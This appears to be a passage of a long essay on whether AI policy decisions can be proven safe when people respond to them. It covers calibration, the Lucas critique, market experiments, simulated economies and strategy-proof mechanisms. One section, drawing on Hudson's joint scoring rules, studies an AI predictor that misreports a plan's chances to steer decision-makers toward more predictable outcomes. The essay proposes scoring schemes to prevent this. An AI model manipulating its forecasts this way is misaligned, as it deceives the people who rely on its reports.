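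Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be terrible. Perdomo's example works with any event, so suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a bank will fail. Depositors respond so strongly that the true chance follows her forecast, ending up one percentage point higher if the forecast is 50% or less and one point lower otherwise. No forecast is exactly right. But if she chooses at random between 50% and a tiny amount more, her calibration error can be made as small as she likes, while about half the banks fail.

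Her forecasts also have the highest average squared error possible here, 0.25, and explain none of the variation in which banks fail. If she had forecast 0%, her error would have been 0.01, and only 1% of the banks would have failed.

A forecast of 100% would also have an error of 0.01, because 99% of the banks would fail. Accuracy is therefore no better a goal than calibration. It rates ruining nearly all the banks as highly as saving nearly all of them, while calibration allows a forecast under which half of them fail. Hospitals face a real version of this problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes models that predict a patient's death, after which doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Other models predict that a patient will soon return to hospital, which leads to extra care that keeps the patient at home. In the records, the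 prediction of death looks correct and the prediction of a return looks wrong, so checking calibration alone would favour the more harmful model.

### Asking about each action separately

One way to avoid this circularity is to ask the AI what would happen under each possible action. For example, the government asks how much cash the banks would hold with a fund of 5, with a fund of 10 and so on, rather than how much they will hold. Its choice of fund cannot make these answers false, because each answer already assumes a particular fund size.

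Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains how this creates a new problem if training rewards the AI for accuracy, because the AI can score higher by talking decision-makers out of the better plan. Suppose the government wants all the banks to survive, which has a 50% chance under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B. The AI's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happened. If it answers honestly, the government chooses plan A and the AI's expected score is −0.69. If it claims that plan A has only a 20% chance, the government chooses plan B, and the AI's expected score rises to −0.56 because the outcome of plan B is easier to predict.

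Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that, with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can reliably lead the government to the best action. Hudson instead uses at least two predictors and scores each by how much it beats the others. The government judges each plan by the most favourable prediction it receives. If one predictor reports 20% for plan A, another can report the true 50%. The government then chooses plan A, and the honest predictor outscores the other by 0.22 on average. A predictor gains nothing by steering the government to plan B, because an outcome that is easier to predict raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the government takes the action it would most prefer if it knew the truth. In a toy environment, training on this score made predictions more accurate and could remove manipulative behaviour a model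 had already learned.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they have all learned from records made before the fund existed, they may all predict that the banks will hold 12 units under any fund. They would tie, and their scores would not reveal the mistake. The scores also depend only on the plan the government carries out, so predictions about rejected plans may stay untested. If the banks' customers can read the predictions too, a prediction could also change the outcome through their reaction, even if the government's action stays the same.

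In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a predictor that would have no goals in the world and so no stake in the outcome. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates whether a particular action proposed by another AI would cause harm.

A predictor of this kind would have no incentive to make plan A look worse than it is, but it may be hard to build. Hudson notes that competition between companies could produce predictors that steer outcomes, even if nobody trains them to. A company that keeps whichever predictor has the best record may end up with one that makes the world easier to predict.

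An honest predictor must also be asked the right question, which is how much the banks would hold with a fund of 10, not how much they hold without one. A Scientist AI that had only seen banks without a fund could answer this wrongly even with no motive to deceive. If it handled uncertainty well, it would give a wide range. But if that range included the banks cutting their holdings by 0.75 units or more for each unit of the fund, the smallest fund a verifier could approve would be 16, which covers every withdrawal without the banks' help.

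## Can people's responses be learned before the AI acts?

The closed-loop proof for the rescue fund depends on a good estimate of how much the banks will cut their cash for each unit of the fund. The AI needs this estimate before it announces anything, and could get it by studying how people reacted to earlier policies, running an experiment, or simulating the people involved.

### Learning from past surprises

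Lucas objected to relying on past data because people behave differently once they expect a different policy. But governments sometimes depart from their usual policy without warning, which economists call a policy shock. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that, under certain assumptions, a researcher who knows the effects of enough different policy shocks can predict what would happen under an untried rule without a full model of the economy.

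Suppose oil prices jump, and a central bank responds as it usually does. In the past, the bank has also surprised people in two ways. In surprise A, it raised its interest rate for a year. In surprise B, it announced that it would raise the rate the following year. The numbers below are invented and show changes in percentage points.

| Event | Rate this year | Rate next year | Inflation this year | Inflation next year |
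|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock, with the usual response | +1 | +0.5 | +3 | +2 |
| Surprise A | +1 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Surprise B | 0 | +1 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

The bank's usual response has the same path as one A plus half a B, which together lower inflation by 0.7 points this year and 0.4 next year. If the bank had left its rate alone, the oil shock would therefore have raised inflation by 3.7 points this year and 2.4 next year.

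The same numbers can be used to test a new rule, such as raising the rate by half a point for every point of extra inflation. The researcher looks for amounts a and b of the two surprises that make the rule hold in both years:

1 + a = 0.5(3 − 0.4a − 0.6b)

0.5 + b = 0.5(2 − 0.2a − 0.4b)

The solution is a = 0.32 and b = 0.39. Under the new rule, the rate would rise by 1.32 points and then 0.89, and inflation by 2.64 and then 1.78.

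An older method, by Christopher Sims and Tao Zha, repeats a single kind of surprise. To remove the bank's response to the oil shock, it would subtract one A this year and half an A next year. It would predict 3.4 points of extra inflation this year instead of 3.7. The 0.3-point difference is the effect of people knowing this year that the rate will also be high next year. McKay and Wolf compared the methods in a simulated economy where they knew the right answer. Using one kind of surprise gave the wrong prediction, using two kinds came closer, and using the full set gave exactly the right answer.

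The method needs as many kinds of shock as there are periods in which the rule has to hold. A rule covering five years of quarterly decisions needs twenty, each with a different path for the interest rate. McKay and Wolf had two from American data, one with a short-lived effect on interest rates and one with a more gradual effect. Because two were too few, they chose the mixture that came closest to each new rule. They tested five rules for responding to a fall in investment, and the mixture came close to all of them except a fixed interest rate. A safety proof would still have to allow for the gap between the rule the AI follows and the nearest one that can be built from the observed shocks.

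The method also assumes linearity, which lets the researcher scale the shocks and add them together. A surprise twice as large must have twice the effect, and the effect must be the same in a boom as in a recession. Suppose banks ignore changes of less than one unit in a rescue fund, because adjusting to them isn't worth the trouble. A history of half-unit surprises would show no response, so a researcher who multiplied that response by twenty would predict no response to a fund of 10 units.

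The other main assumption is that policy affects people only through the path they expect for the interest rate, or whatever else the government controls. If so, it doesn't matter whether a committee or an AI sets the rate, as long as people expect the same path. This is encouraging for an AI that takes over a policy with a long history. But the assumption fails when people treat the policymaker's decisions as information about the economy, as forecasters seem to do when the Federal Reserve surprises them. People would have even more reason to do this with an AI they think knows more than the Federal Reserve.

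McKay and Wolf describe their results as robust to the Lucas critique under these assumptions, but the assumptions exclude much of Lucas's own example. His sellers have to guess whether a price rise is local or general, and models with that kind of guessing are the main exception McKay and Wolf name. They also say their results are unlikely to apply to policies that move the economy's long-run average, such as a new inflation target, and Lucas's government was trying to run permanently higher inflation.

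Barnichon and Mesters (2023), in *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy*, use policy shocks to judge a single decision. They need a forecast of what will happen under the decision and the effects of a policy shock. Suppose a central bank expects inflation to be 1 point above its target and unemployment 0.5 points above, and cares equally about both. From past shocks, it knows that raising its rate by one point lowers inflation by 0.4 points and raises unemployment by 0.2. The change in the rate that minimises the sum of the squared misses is

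(0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 1.5 points

If the answer is zero, the bank cannot improve its decision by changing the rate. An earlier version, *A Sufficient Statistics Approach for Macro Policy Evaluation* (2022), applies the test to the Federal Reserve and finds that its rate since 1990 was off by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average. If researchers know the effects of only some kinds of shock, the test can still detect a bad decision and improve it, but it cannot show that a decision is the best one.

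Estimates of these effects are uncertain, but economists often treat them as exact when they choose a policy. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, simulated this practice using estimates from American data. Treating the estimates as exact did worse than allowing for uncertainty in at least 95% of the simulated cases. It made the typical loss, compared with the best policy, about three times as large when the central bank announced its path in advance, and almost eight times as large when it surprised people each period.

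Past surprises are therefore most useful for an AI that adjusts an existing policy, such as an interest rate. They can't help with a country's first rescue fund.

### Experimenting on a whole market

The government could instead try the fund on a few banks. Suppose it offers the fund to 4 of the country's 400 banks, and they cut their cash by 0.3 units for each unit of the fund. The AI calculates that a fund of 5.7 is enough for everyone, because 12 − 0.3 × 5.7 + 5.7 = 16.

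But the banks also watch each other. A bank whose rivals lend out more of their cash loses business unless it does the same. Suppose each bank cuts 0.3 units for each unit of its own fund, plus half of whatever the average bank cuts. In the trial, the average bank cut almost nothing, so the second part didn't show up. Once every bank has the fund, the cut k satisfies

k = 0.3 + 0.5k

which gives k = 0.6. Each bank then has about 14.3 units in a crisis and is 1.7 short. Repeating the trial with another four banks would give 0.3 again, so the AI would become more confident in the wrong number.

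Stefan Wager and Kuang Xu address this problem in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (2021) for markets such as a ride-hailing service, where a platform chooses how much to pay its drivers. The platform changes every driver's pay by a tiny random amount, up for some and down for others, instead of giving a few drivers a large raise. The changes cancel out on average, so the market as a whole barely moves. Comparing the two groups shows how drivers respond to their own pay.

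The platform then has to work out what would happen if it raised everyone's pay. Suppose drivers care only about their expected earnings, and 1% higher earnings bring out 2% more drivers. If everyone's pay rises by 1%, more drivers compete for the same passengers. If x% more drivers means x% fewer passengers for each, their earnings rise by only 1 − x percent, so

x = 2(1 − x)

and x is about 0.67. Applying the response in a small trial to everyone would have predicted 2%, three times too much.

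This works because pay and crowding both affect drivers through their earnings. The platform can measure the response to pay, and it knows how passengers are shared among drivers, so it can calculate the response to crowding. The same experiment on banks would give half of them a fund of 5.1 and the other half a fund of 4.9. It would measure the 0.3 but not the 0.5, because a bank's wish to keep up with its rivals is different from its wish to rely on the fund. The government might learn about the 0.5 by giving the fund to every bank in some regions and none in others, but only if banks in different regions don't compete.

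Wager and Xu's method also finds the response only near the current policy. The platform uses that estimate to change the policy slightly, then experiments again. A safety proof for a fund of 10 would need either a series of such changes or an assumption that the response stays the same from 5 to 10.

### Training a policy on simulated people

A simulation makes it possible to try policies on everyone at once without harming anybody. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce built a small virtual economy in which four workers gather materials, trade and build houses. The workers learned by trial and error to do well for themselves, while an AI planner learned to set taxes that made the economy productive and equal. Because the workers kept learning, they could respond to each new tax. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes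 to pay less tax overall.

The researchers compared the planner with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In one version, the best tax rate on the next dollar of income is

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a·e)

where G is the weight that society gives to people with higher incomes, a describes how quickly high incomes become rarer, and e is how strongly people's income responds to taxes. With G = 0.25 and a = 1.5, the best rate is 50% if e is 0.5 and 33% if e is 1. The formula takes e as fixed, although e may change once the government changes the tax.

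In the simulation, the AI planner's taxes beat Saez's formula by 16% on a combined measure of equality and productivity. When roughly a hundred people recruited online played a version of the game for money, the planner's taxes gave about the same balance of equality and productivity as Saez's, but did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to the poor.

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained neural networks to imitate people playing an investment game. Groups of four players received unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among the players. The networks learned from 756 people who had played under several different rules. The researchers then had an AI search for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations,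 and tested that rule on new people. The study involved 4,776 participants in total.

The AI's rule won a majority against the standard alternatives, including equal shares and giving each player what their own contributions had earned. It rewarded people for the share of their money they put in rather than the amount, and gave almost nothing to people who contributed little.

In a later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (2025), Koster and colleagues used a game in which a shared pool survives only if players return some of what they receive from it. They again trained an AI on imitations of real players. When real groups of four played, the AI's policy produced more for them than the simpler policies tested. The AI gave generously when the pool was full and temporarily gave less to players who kept too much. The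 researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated the AI's policy. This rule worked about as well and was more popular.

These are some of the best results for learning people's responses in advance, because the researchers chose a policy using simulated people and then tested it on real ones. This probably worked partly because the first group had already played under a range of rules, so the new rule wasn't very different from anything in the data. The games were also short, and players could do little except keep or share money, whereas a bank can hire lawyers, lobby the government or invent a new kind of loan. A rule can also win a majority even if many people respond badly to it, but a safety proof may have to cover everyone.

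### Populations of language models

Since then, researchers have used large language models to simulate the people. A language model needs no training on a particular game and can play a teacher or a business owner from a short description.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The workers had earning abilities that matched American census data, and they chose how many hours to work. Another copy of the model acted as the planner and set their taxes. The planner reached 62% of the best possible welfare when it changed taxes every 8 steps, and 90% when it waited 128 steps, which gave the workers time to adapt. An AI that measures people's responses before they have finished adapting can make the same mistake as the planner that changed taxes too soon.

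In one version, the workers also voted on whether to replace the planner. Karten and colleagues claim that this "mitigates the Lucas critique" because the rules can change along with the economy. But Lucas asked whether a model correctly predicts how people will respond to a new rule. A vote inside the simulation can replace a bad rule, but it can't show that real people would respond as the simulated workers do.

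The workers' ability to change their hours after a tax change is more relevant to Lucas's argument, but their responses may not be realistic. Matching the census shows that their starting incomes are realistic, but not that they respond to taxes as real people would. In one version, workers who were dissatisfied with their taxes lost utility, and the language models chose the size of this penalty. A single tax bracket out of line with a worker's preferences could halve her utility. It's far from clear that real voters care this much about taxes, and the size of the penalty affects which taxes the planner chooses.

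Results from a simulation can also look more certain than they are. Zhong, Su and Witbrock (2026), in *Separating Diagnosis from Control*, tested ways of reducing loneliness among 30 simulated residents of a care home. Their method cut loneliness by 15% and beat the alternatives with high statistical significance. But they had no data from a real care home to check the results against, and the simulation varied little from run to run. More runs would have increased the statistical significance without adding evidence about real residents.

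A better test would try the same policy in several different simulations. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) designed such a test in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*. A language model would set monetary or fiscal policy in six existing economic models, and the researchers would also test it in models it hadn't trained on. They plan to report the results for each economic model separately, including the worst, so that a good average doesn't obscure a failure in one of them. A policy that works in all six could still fail in reality if all six share the same wrong assumption about how people behave.

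Some researchers think prediction is the wrong goal. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent over a year working with a university's emergency team and simulated a graduation ceremony with 13,000 language-model agents. The simulations helped the team train volunteers and plan evacuations, but the team didn't use them to forecast what a crowd would do. Chen (2026) argues in *Human-Simulation Interaction* that more accurate simulations won't be enough to earn policymakers' trust, and that people should use them to explore what could happen.

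A simulation could help in preparing a safety proof by revealing, for example, that banks might respond to the fund by lending more to each other, which the AI had left out of its model. But Chen also points out that language models tend to produce likely outputs rather than unusual ones. The response that breaks a guarantee may well be unusual, so a simulation that never produces it is only weak evidence that it won't happen.

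### An actor unlike any before

All these methods rely on people's responses to something other than the AI. Past data shows how they responded to governments, and experiments usually show how they respond to a small or temporary version of the policy. Language models learn mostly from what people wrote before the AI existed.

Sometimes the difference won't matter. A shopper probably buys less bread when the price rises, whether a person or an AI set the price. The difference matters more when people's response depends on what they believe about the AI. Suppose governments have promised banks several rescues that came late or not at all. The banks would have learned not to rely on such promises, and a study of them would find a weak response. No amount of data on those promises would show how much more the banks would rely on one that came with a proof.

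People may also change their behaviour because they know someone is modelling them. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had people play a bargaining game in which they could accept or reject offers of money. Those who believed their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, even though this cost them money. A model trained on their choices would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers when no one is learning from their choices.

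The banks have a stronger reason to mislead the AI. Suppose they want a large fund and know that the government is running a trial to decide its size. If during the trial they cut their cash by 0.7 units per unit of the fund, instead of 0.6, the AI will conclude that it needs a fund of 13.3 instead of 10. The banks will be safe, but the public will pay for a larger fund than necessary. If the government has threatened to cancel the fund when banks rely on it too much, the banks have a reason to cut only 0.5. The AI will then set up a fund of 8, and when the banks go back to cutting 0.6, each will be 0.8 units short in a crisis.

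## Can rules be designed so that strategic responses do no harm?

The banks had a reason to mislead the AI because the size of the fund depended on how they behaved during the trial. A different rule might have removed that reason. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people can pursue their own interests without spoiling the result. In some cases, the designer does not need to know what people believe or how their beliefs will change.

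### An auction that needs no forecast of beliefs

Suppose a city sells a taxi licence, and one bidder thinks it is worth 40. Everyone submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The table shows what this bidder gains from three possible bids, depending on the highest bid anyone else makes.

| Her bid | Highest other bid is 25 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
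| 30 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 15 | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Bidding 40 is at least as good as the other bids in every column. If she bids less, she may lose a licence she could have had for less than it is worth to her. If she bids more, she can win extra auctions only when the price is above 40. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if nobody gains by misreporting what they want, whatever others do.

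If the winner had to pay her own bid, her best bid would depend on what she expected the others to bid. She should bid just over 25 if she expects their highest bid to be 25, and just over 35 if she expects 35. The others are guessing about her too, so a model of this auction has to include what the bidders believe about each other. A newspaper article about the auction could change those beliefs and make the model wrong. In the second-price auction, her best bid would still be 40 after the same article.

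To choose a good minimum price, the city still has to estimate what the licence is worth to people. The licence goes to the bidder who values it most, but if nobody else thinks it is worth more than 10, the city gets only 10. It could get 30 by refusing bids below 30, but then it would sell nothing if the two highest values were 25 and 20.

### Guarantees that hold whatever people believe

In the 1980s, the economist Robert Wilson complained that game theory relied too heavily on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. The economist Shengwu Li illustrates the problem in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) with a buyer and a seller who each write down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The seller's best price depends on what she thinks the buyer will write, which depends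 on what the buyer thinks she will write, and so on.

A simpler rule lets the seller name a price, which the buyer can accept or refuse. The buyer should accept if the item is worth more to him than the price, so the seller only has to estimate its value to him. Suppose it costs her 20 to make, and she thinks any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Her expected profit is highest at a price of 60. If she is right about the values, they will trade 40% of the time, although both could gain from a trade 80% of the time. The missed trades would have produced a quarter of the total possible gains.

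In *Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2005) asked which goals a planner can meet whatever people believe about each other. They compared this with a condition that does not mention beliefs: if everyone reports truthfully, nobody would want to change their report after learning everyone else's information. They proved that the two requirements are equivalent in several important settings, including when the planner wants a single definite outcome for each combination of people's information, and when people value money in the same simple way as the bidders above and the planner can charge or pay them any amount. The equivalence can fail if the payments have to add up to zero. A planner may then be able to meet a goal under all beliefs even though no rule satisfies the second condition.

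A safety specification can make the same kind of demand. Let B be a set of beliefs that people might hold, and let M_b be a model in which they hold beliefs b and do what is best for them given those beliefs. The verifier then has to show that

M_b, π ⊨ φ for every b in B

If φ requires the licence to go to the bidder who values it most, the second-price auction satisfies φ even when B contains every possible belief. This makes φ a response-robust specification, meaning it can be shown to hold for every human response in a stated set. The set here contains only sensible responses, so the proof doesn't cover bidders who make mistakes.

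### What no voting rule can do

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that strategy-proof rules are often impossible. Suppose a rule uses each voter's ranking of the candidates to pick one winner, without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three candidates can win, then either the rule has a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

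For example, an AI might ask three towns to rank four sites for a hospital, and give each site 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. The first town ranks them A, B, C, D. The other two rank them C, B, D, A. Site C wins with 7 points to B's 6. But if the first town claims to rank them B, A, D, C, then B, which it prefers to C, wins by 7 points to 6. The theorem implies that no other way of counting the rankings would prevent this in every case, unless it made one town a dictator or ruled out all but two of the sites.

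The theorem doesn't apply to the auction because the bidders' preferences are limited. Each bidder cares only about whether she gets the licence and what she pays.

Votes on a single number can escape it too. Suppose three banks vote on the size of the rescue fund. Their favourite sizes are 4, 7 and 12 units, and each prefers sizes closer to its favourite. If the AI picks the middle vote, the fund is 7. The bank that wants 4 can't lower this by voting for 0, and the bank that wants 12 can't raise it by voting for 100, so they may as well vote honestly. This strategy-proof rule lets the AI learn what the banks want, but the result can still be unsafe. According to the closed-loop model, the fund needs 10 units, so a fund of 7 would leave every bank short in a crisis.

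### Misreporting when honesty is best

Strategy-proofness helps a safety proof only if people notice that honesty is best for them. In a 1987 laboratory experiment by John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin, many didn't. People played 30 rounds of either a second-price auction or an ascending auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. A bidder does best by bidding her value in the second-price auction, or by staying in the ascending auction until the price reaches her value. According to Li's survey, the price matched the theoretical prediction in 76% of the ascending auctions, but in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions.

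Overbidding is within the rules, but it can defeat the guarantee that the licence goes to the bidder who values it most. If a bidder who values it at 35 bids 45, and the bidder who values it at 40 bids 40, the first bidder wins, pays 40 and loses 5.

The stakes are much higher in the American residency match, which assigns graduating medical students to their first jobs. Students and hospital programmes rank each other, and a computer applies to the first programme on each student's list. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, and the computer then applies to the next programme on each rejected student's list. No place is final until the end, so a student loses nothing by listing an unlikely favourite first.

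The actual match includes adjustments, such as those for couples, and is not perfectly strategy-proof. But *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) cites simulations of five years of data in which at most nine of the 20,000 to 25,000 students each year could have gained by misreporting their preferences.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 medical students who had just submitted their real rankings of residency programmes. The students ranked five imaginary programmes, which paid different amounts in gift cards, and were told that the standard match algorithm would place them. The best strategy was to rank the programmes by how much they paid, but 23% of the students ranked them differently. Those students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the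 others. Misreporting explains only part of the difference, because students who had been given low test scores for the exercise misreported more often and would have earned less anyway.

It is harder to tell how many students misreport in the real match, since nobody else knows what they want. In Rees-Jones's survey, 17% said their list did not match their true preferences. Li quotes this figure as evidence of misreporting, but only 5% of the students said they had misreported for strategic reasons. Most of the others in the 17% mentioned things like family or location, which they may not have counted as part of their "preferences".

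Scholarships provide clearer evidence. In *The limits of incentives in economic matching procedures*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer (2021) found that some applicants in a match for graduate psychology programmes in Israel ranked a place without funding above the same place with funding. Undergraduate applicants in Hungary have done the same, even though the scholarships were worth thousands of euros.

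Some of these people may not be confused. A student who hates disappointment might avoid putting a scholarship she doesn't expect to win at the top of her list. But an AI that treats the lists as true preferences will be wrong about her whether she did this deliberately or out of confusion.

Telling people that honesty is best doesn't fully solve the problem, and they sometimes have good reason to doubt it. The residency match once told students that its rules rewarded honesty when they did not, and Google made a similar mistake about its advertising auctions.

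### Making the best choice obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from any point where it first differs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best. A rule is obviously strategy-proof if everyone has an obviously dominant strategy.

The ascending auction meets this standard. Suppose the price is 30 and the bidder values the licence at 40. If she quits now, she gets nothing. If she plans to stay until 40, the worst she can do is also get nothing, so she can see that staying is right without thinking about what others will do. The second-price auction doesn't meet the standard, because the best outcome of bidding 50, winning at a low price, is better than the worst outcome of bidding 40, which is losing. She has to work through the cases in the table to see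 that bidding 50 never helps.

Li tested the idea on 144 people in groups of four. Some groups bid in second-price auctions and others in ascending auctions. The ascending auctions ended within $2 of the predicted price 31 percentage points more often than the second-price auctions. In the last five of ten rounds, the average error was $1.77 in the ascending auctions and $4.99 in the second-price auctions.

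Li also had people divide four cash prizes. In one version, the players submitted rankings and a computer went through them in turn, giving each player the highest-ranked prize still left. In the other, the players took turns picking a prize, which is obviously strategy-proof. The outcome differed from the prediction in 36% of the games with rankings, but in only 7% of the games where players picked. When Li repeated the experiment with new players, a single round and prizes twelve times as large, the figures were 40% and 8%.

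The experiment shows that some strategy-proof rules work much better than others, but Li's standard may not explain why. A winning position in chess has an obviously dominant strategy, because the worst result of playing it is a win, yet good players often miss it. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, argues that ascending auctions help bidders mainly by getting them to compare neighbouring options, such as quitting now and quitting one step later.

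Zhang points to an experiment by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch in which people submitted a sealed bid, then watched a price rise and were dropped from the auction when it reached their bid. This is still a second-price auction, but presenting it this way removed about half of the difference in truthful bidding between the sealed-bid and rising-price formats. Letting people bid as the price rose, which makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, accounted for only another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Most of the rest came from seeing other bidders drop out. People may also have learned from watching the price rise, so the experiment does not settle whether Zhang's explanation is right, but it suggests that a designer can prevent many mistakes by presenting the same rule differently.

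Language models seem to find the same auctions easier that people do. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) ran sealed-bid and ascending auctions with models as the bidders and found that the auction formats ranked in the same order as with human bidders. This will matter if banks or shoppers let AI systems respond to rules for them.

Obvious strategy-proofness also helps when people can't check the designer's calculations. In an auction that ended in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission paid television stations to give up their broadcasting rights. To decide which offers to accept, its computers had to check up to 2.7 million interference constraints. Few stations could have checked this work, but each station only had to follow a series of falling offers and quit when the offer dropped below what staying on the air was worth to it. People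 could respond sensibly to an AI in the same way, even if its policy were too complicated for them to understand.

An ascending auction makes it harder for the seller to cheat bidders. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the seller can claim that this bid was 39 when it was 30. *Bayesian and Randomized Clock Auctions* (2022) cites a proof by Akbarpour and Li that, for a single item, the ascending auction is the only optimal auction that is both strategy-proof and safe from this kind of cheating.

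Obviously strategy-proof rules also have drawbacks. *On the Power of Randomization for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2025) reports that when several items are for sale, no such rule always gets them to the people who value them most, even if each person's value for a bundle is the sum of the values of its items. Li cites a more encouraging result, that an obviously strategy-proof rule can secure at least half of the best possible expected value when the items are substitutes and people's values are independent. For the residency match, no obviously strategy-proof rule can guarantee a stable result, in which no student and programme would both prefer each other to the match they got.

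### Moves outside the rules

Strategy-proofness also assumes that people can do only what the rules describe. Suppose two bidders value the licence at 40 and 35, and nobody else wants it. Normally, the first bidder would win, pay 35 and gain 5. But she could pay the second bidder 10 to stay away. She would then pay the city nothing and gain 30, the second bidder would gain 10, and the city would lose 35. This would work in an ascending auction too.

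Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025) prove in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness* that if an obviously strategy-proof rule can meet a goal, designers can meet it with a rule that resists manipulation by groups as well as individuals. But the proof doesn't cover private payments. Li's theory assumes that the mechanism is the whole interaction, so one player can't pay another afterwards or throw a brick through her window. He notes that when such moves are possible, people often have no dominant strategy.

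Moves outside the rules can be common in medical matches. In surveys described in *Ethical violations and discriminatory behavior in the MedPhys Match*, about 15% of respondents had been offered a medical physics residency outside the match. A tenth said that at least one programme had told them they would not match there, and about three-quarters of those said this had affected their ranking. These conversations took place before the matching algorithm received any rankings, so it could do nothing about them.

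People can also change who takes part. Pelletier-Bui, Schnapp and colleagues (2021), in *Making Our Preference Known*, report that applications to each emergency medicine programme rose markedly over a decade, making it hard for programmes to tell who was really interested. Students can't fix this by ranking programmes honestly if the programmes no longer have time to read applications properly.

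### A cash minimum for the banks

The government could use a rule to avoid estimating how much the banks will rely on the rescue fund. Suppose it requires every bank to hold at least 12 units of cash until a crisis begins, and enforces this. Customers still withdraw 16 units in a crisis, so a fund of 4 is enough, because 12 + 4 = 16. Without the minimum, the banks would cut their cash by 0.6 units for each unit of the fund, leaving 9.6, and each would be 2.4 short. Because the rule prevents these cuts, the proof holds whatever the banks believe about the fund and however much they want to cut.

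Under the closed-loop proof, the fund has to be 10 units per bank, but the banks hold only 6 units of cash. The rule's minimum allows a much smaller fund, but it leaves each bank with 6 fewer units to lend.

Banks will also look for ways around the rule. Suppose it counts another bank's promise to pay on demand as cash. Two banks each lend out 3 units, then promise to pay each other 3. Each now reports 12 units, 9 in cash and 3 in the other's promise. In an ordinary week the promise is as good as cash, because if one bank runs short, the other can pay. In a crisis, both banks demand payment from each other at once and the promises cancel out. Each has 9 + 4 = 13 units and is 3 short, although every report the AI checked showed 12.

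If the government stopped counting promises between banks, the banks might find another asset that pays out in ordinary weeks but not in a crisis. They could also move customers' deposits to a company that isn't legally a bank, or lobby for a lower minimum. If parliament lowered it to 10 units and the banks cut their cash to match, the fund of 4 would leave each bank 2 units short.

Some banks may break the rule. If lending out 3 units earns 0.15 and inspectors catch one offender in three, the fine has to be more than 0.45 to make cheating unprofitable.

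Banks can hire people to study a rule, so they are far less likely than students to misunderstand it, but those people can also look for loopholes. The cash minimum is therefore safest if the AI checks what each asset would pay when every bank needs money at once, not just whether the asset is on the legal list. This is hard to determine, but inspectors can investigate it before a crisis, whereas the banks' response to an untried fund may be impossible to measure in advance.

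### How much of an AI's work fits this approach?

Leonid Hurwicz, an early theorist of mechanism design, imagined each person at a console with dials, whose combined settings determined who produced and received what. The designer could study every possible setting because people could only turn the dials. This approach applies to an AI's work to the extent that people's real choices are limited to a known set of options in the same way.

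Economists have come fairly close to designing rules under which strategic responses do no harm for some valuable tasks: coordinating electricity generation, assigning children to schools, sharing donated goods among food banks and selling loans from the Bank of England. In each case, the designer can list what participants may submit and what they may receive. An AI could run similar systems and rely on a proof that doesn't require forecasting people's beliefs, but it would still need to check for collusion and mistakes.

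In most of their work, finance ministries and central banks have much less control over people's options and payoffs. When a central bank raises its interest rate, a firm can delay a factory, move abroad, change its prices or invent a new kind of loan. Nobody submits a report, and the bank can't choose the payoffs from all these options. An AI that gives advice, negotiates or develops new products has similarly little control.

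The approach probably covers only a small part of what a powerful AI could do, and loopholes may make that part smaller. Banks could use their own AI systems to search for assets that satisfy the cash rule but fail in a crisis. If those systems can find such assets faster than the government can revise the rule, a list of permitted assets that was adequate when the verifier checked it may soon become inadequate.

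## Can a proof cover every way people might respond?

A cash minimum limits the banks' options, but it fails if they find one it doesn't cover. Where nobody can restrict or predict what people do, Dalrymple and colleagues would have the verifier check the safety specification against every combination of behaviours people might choose.

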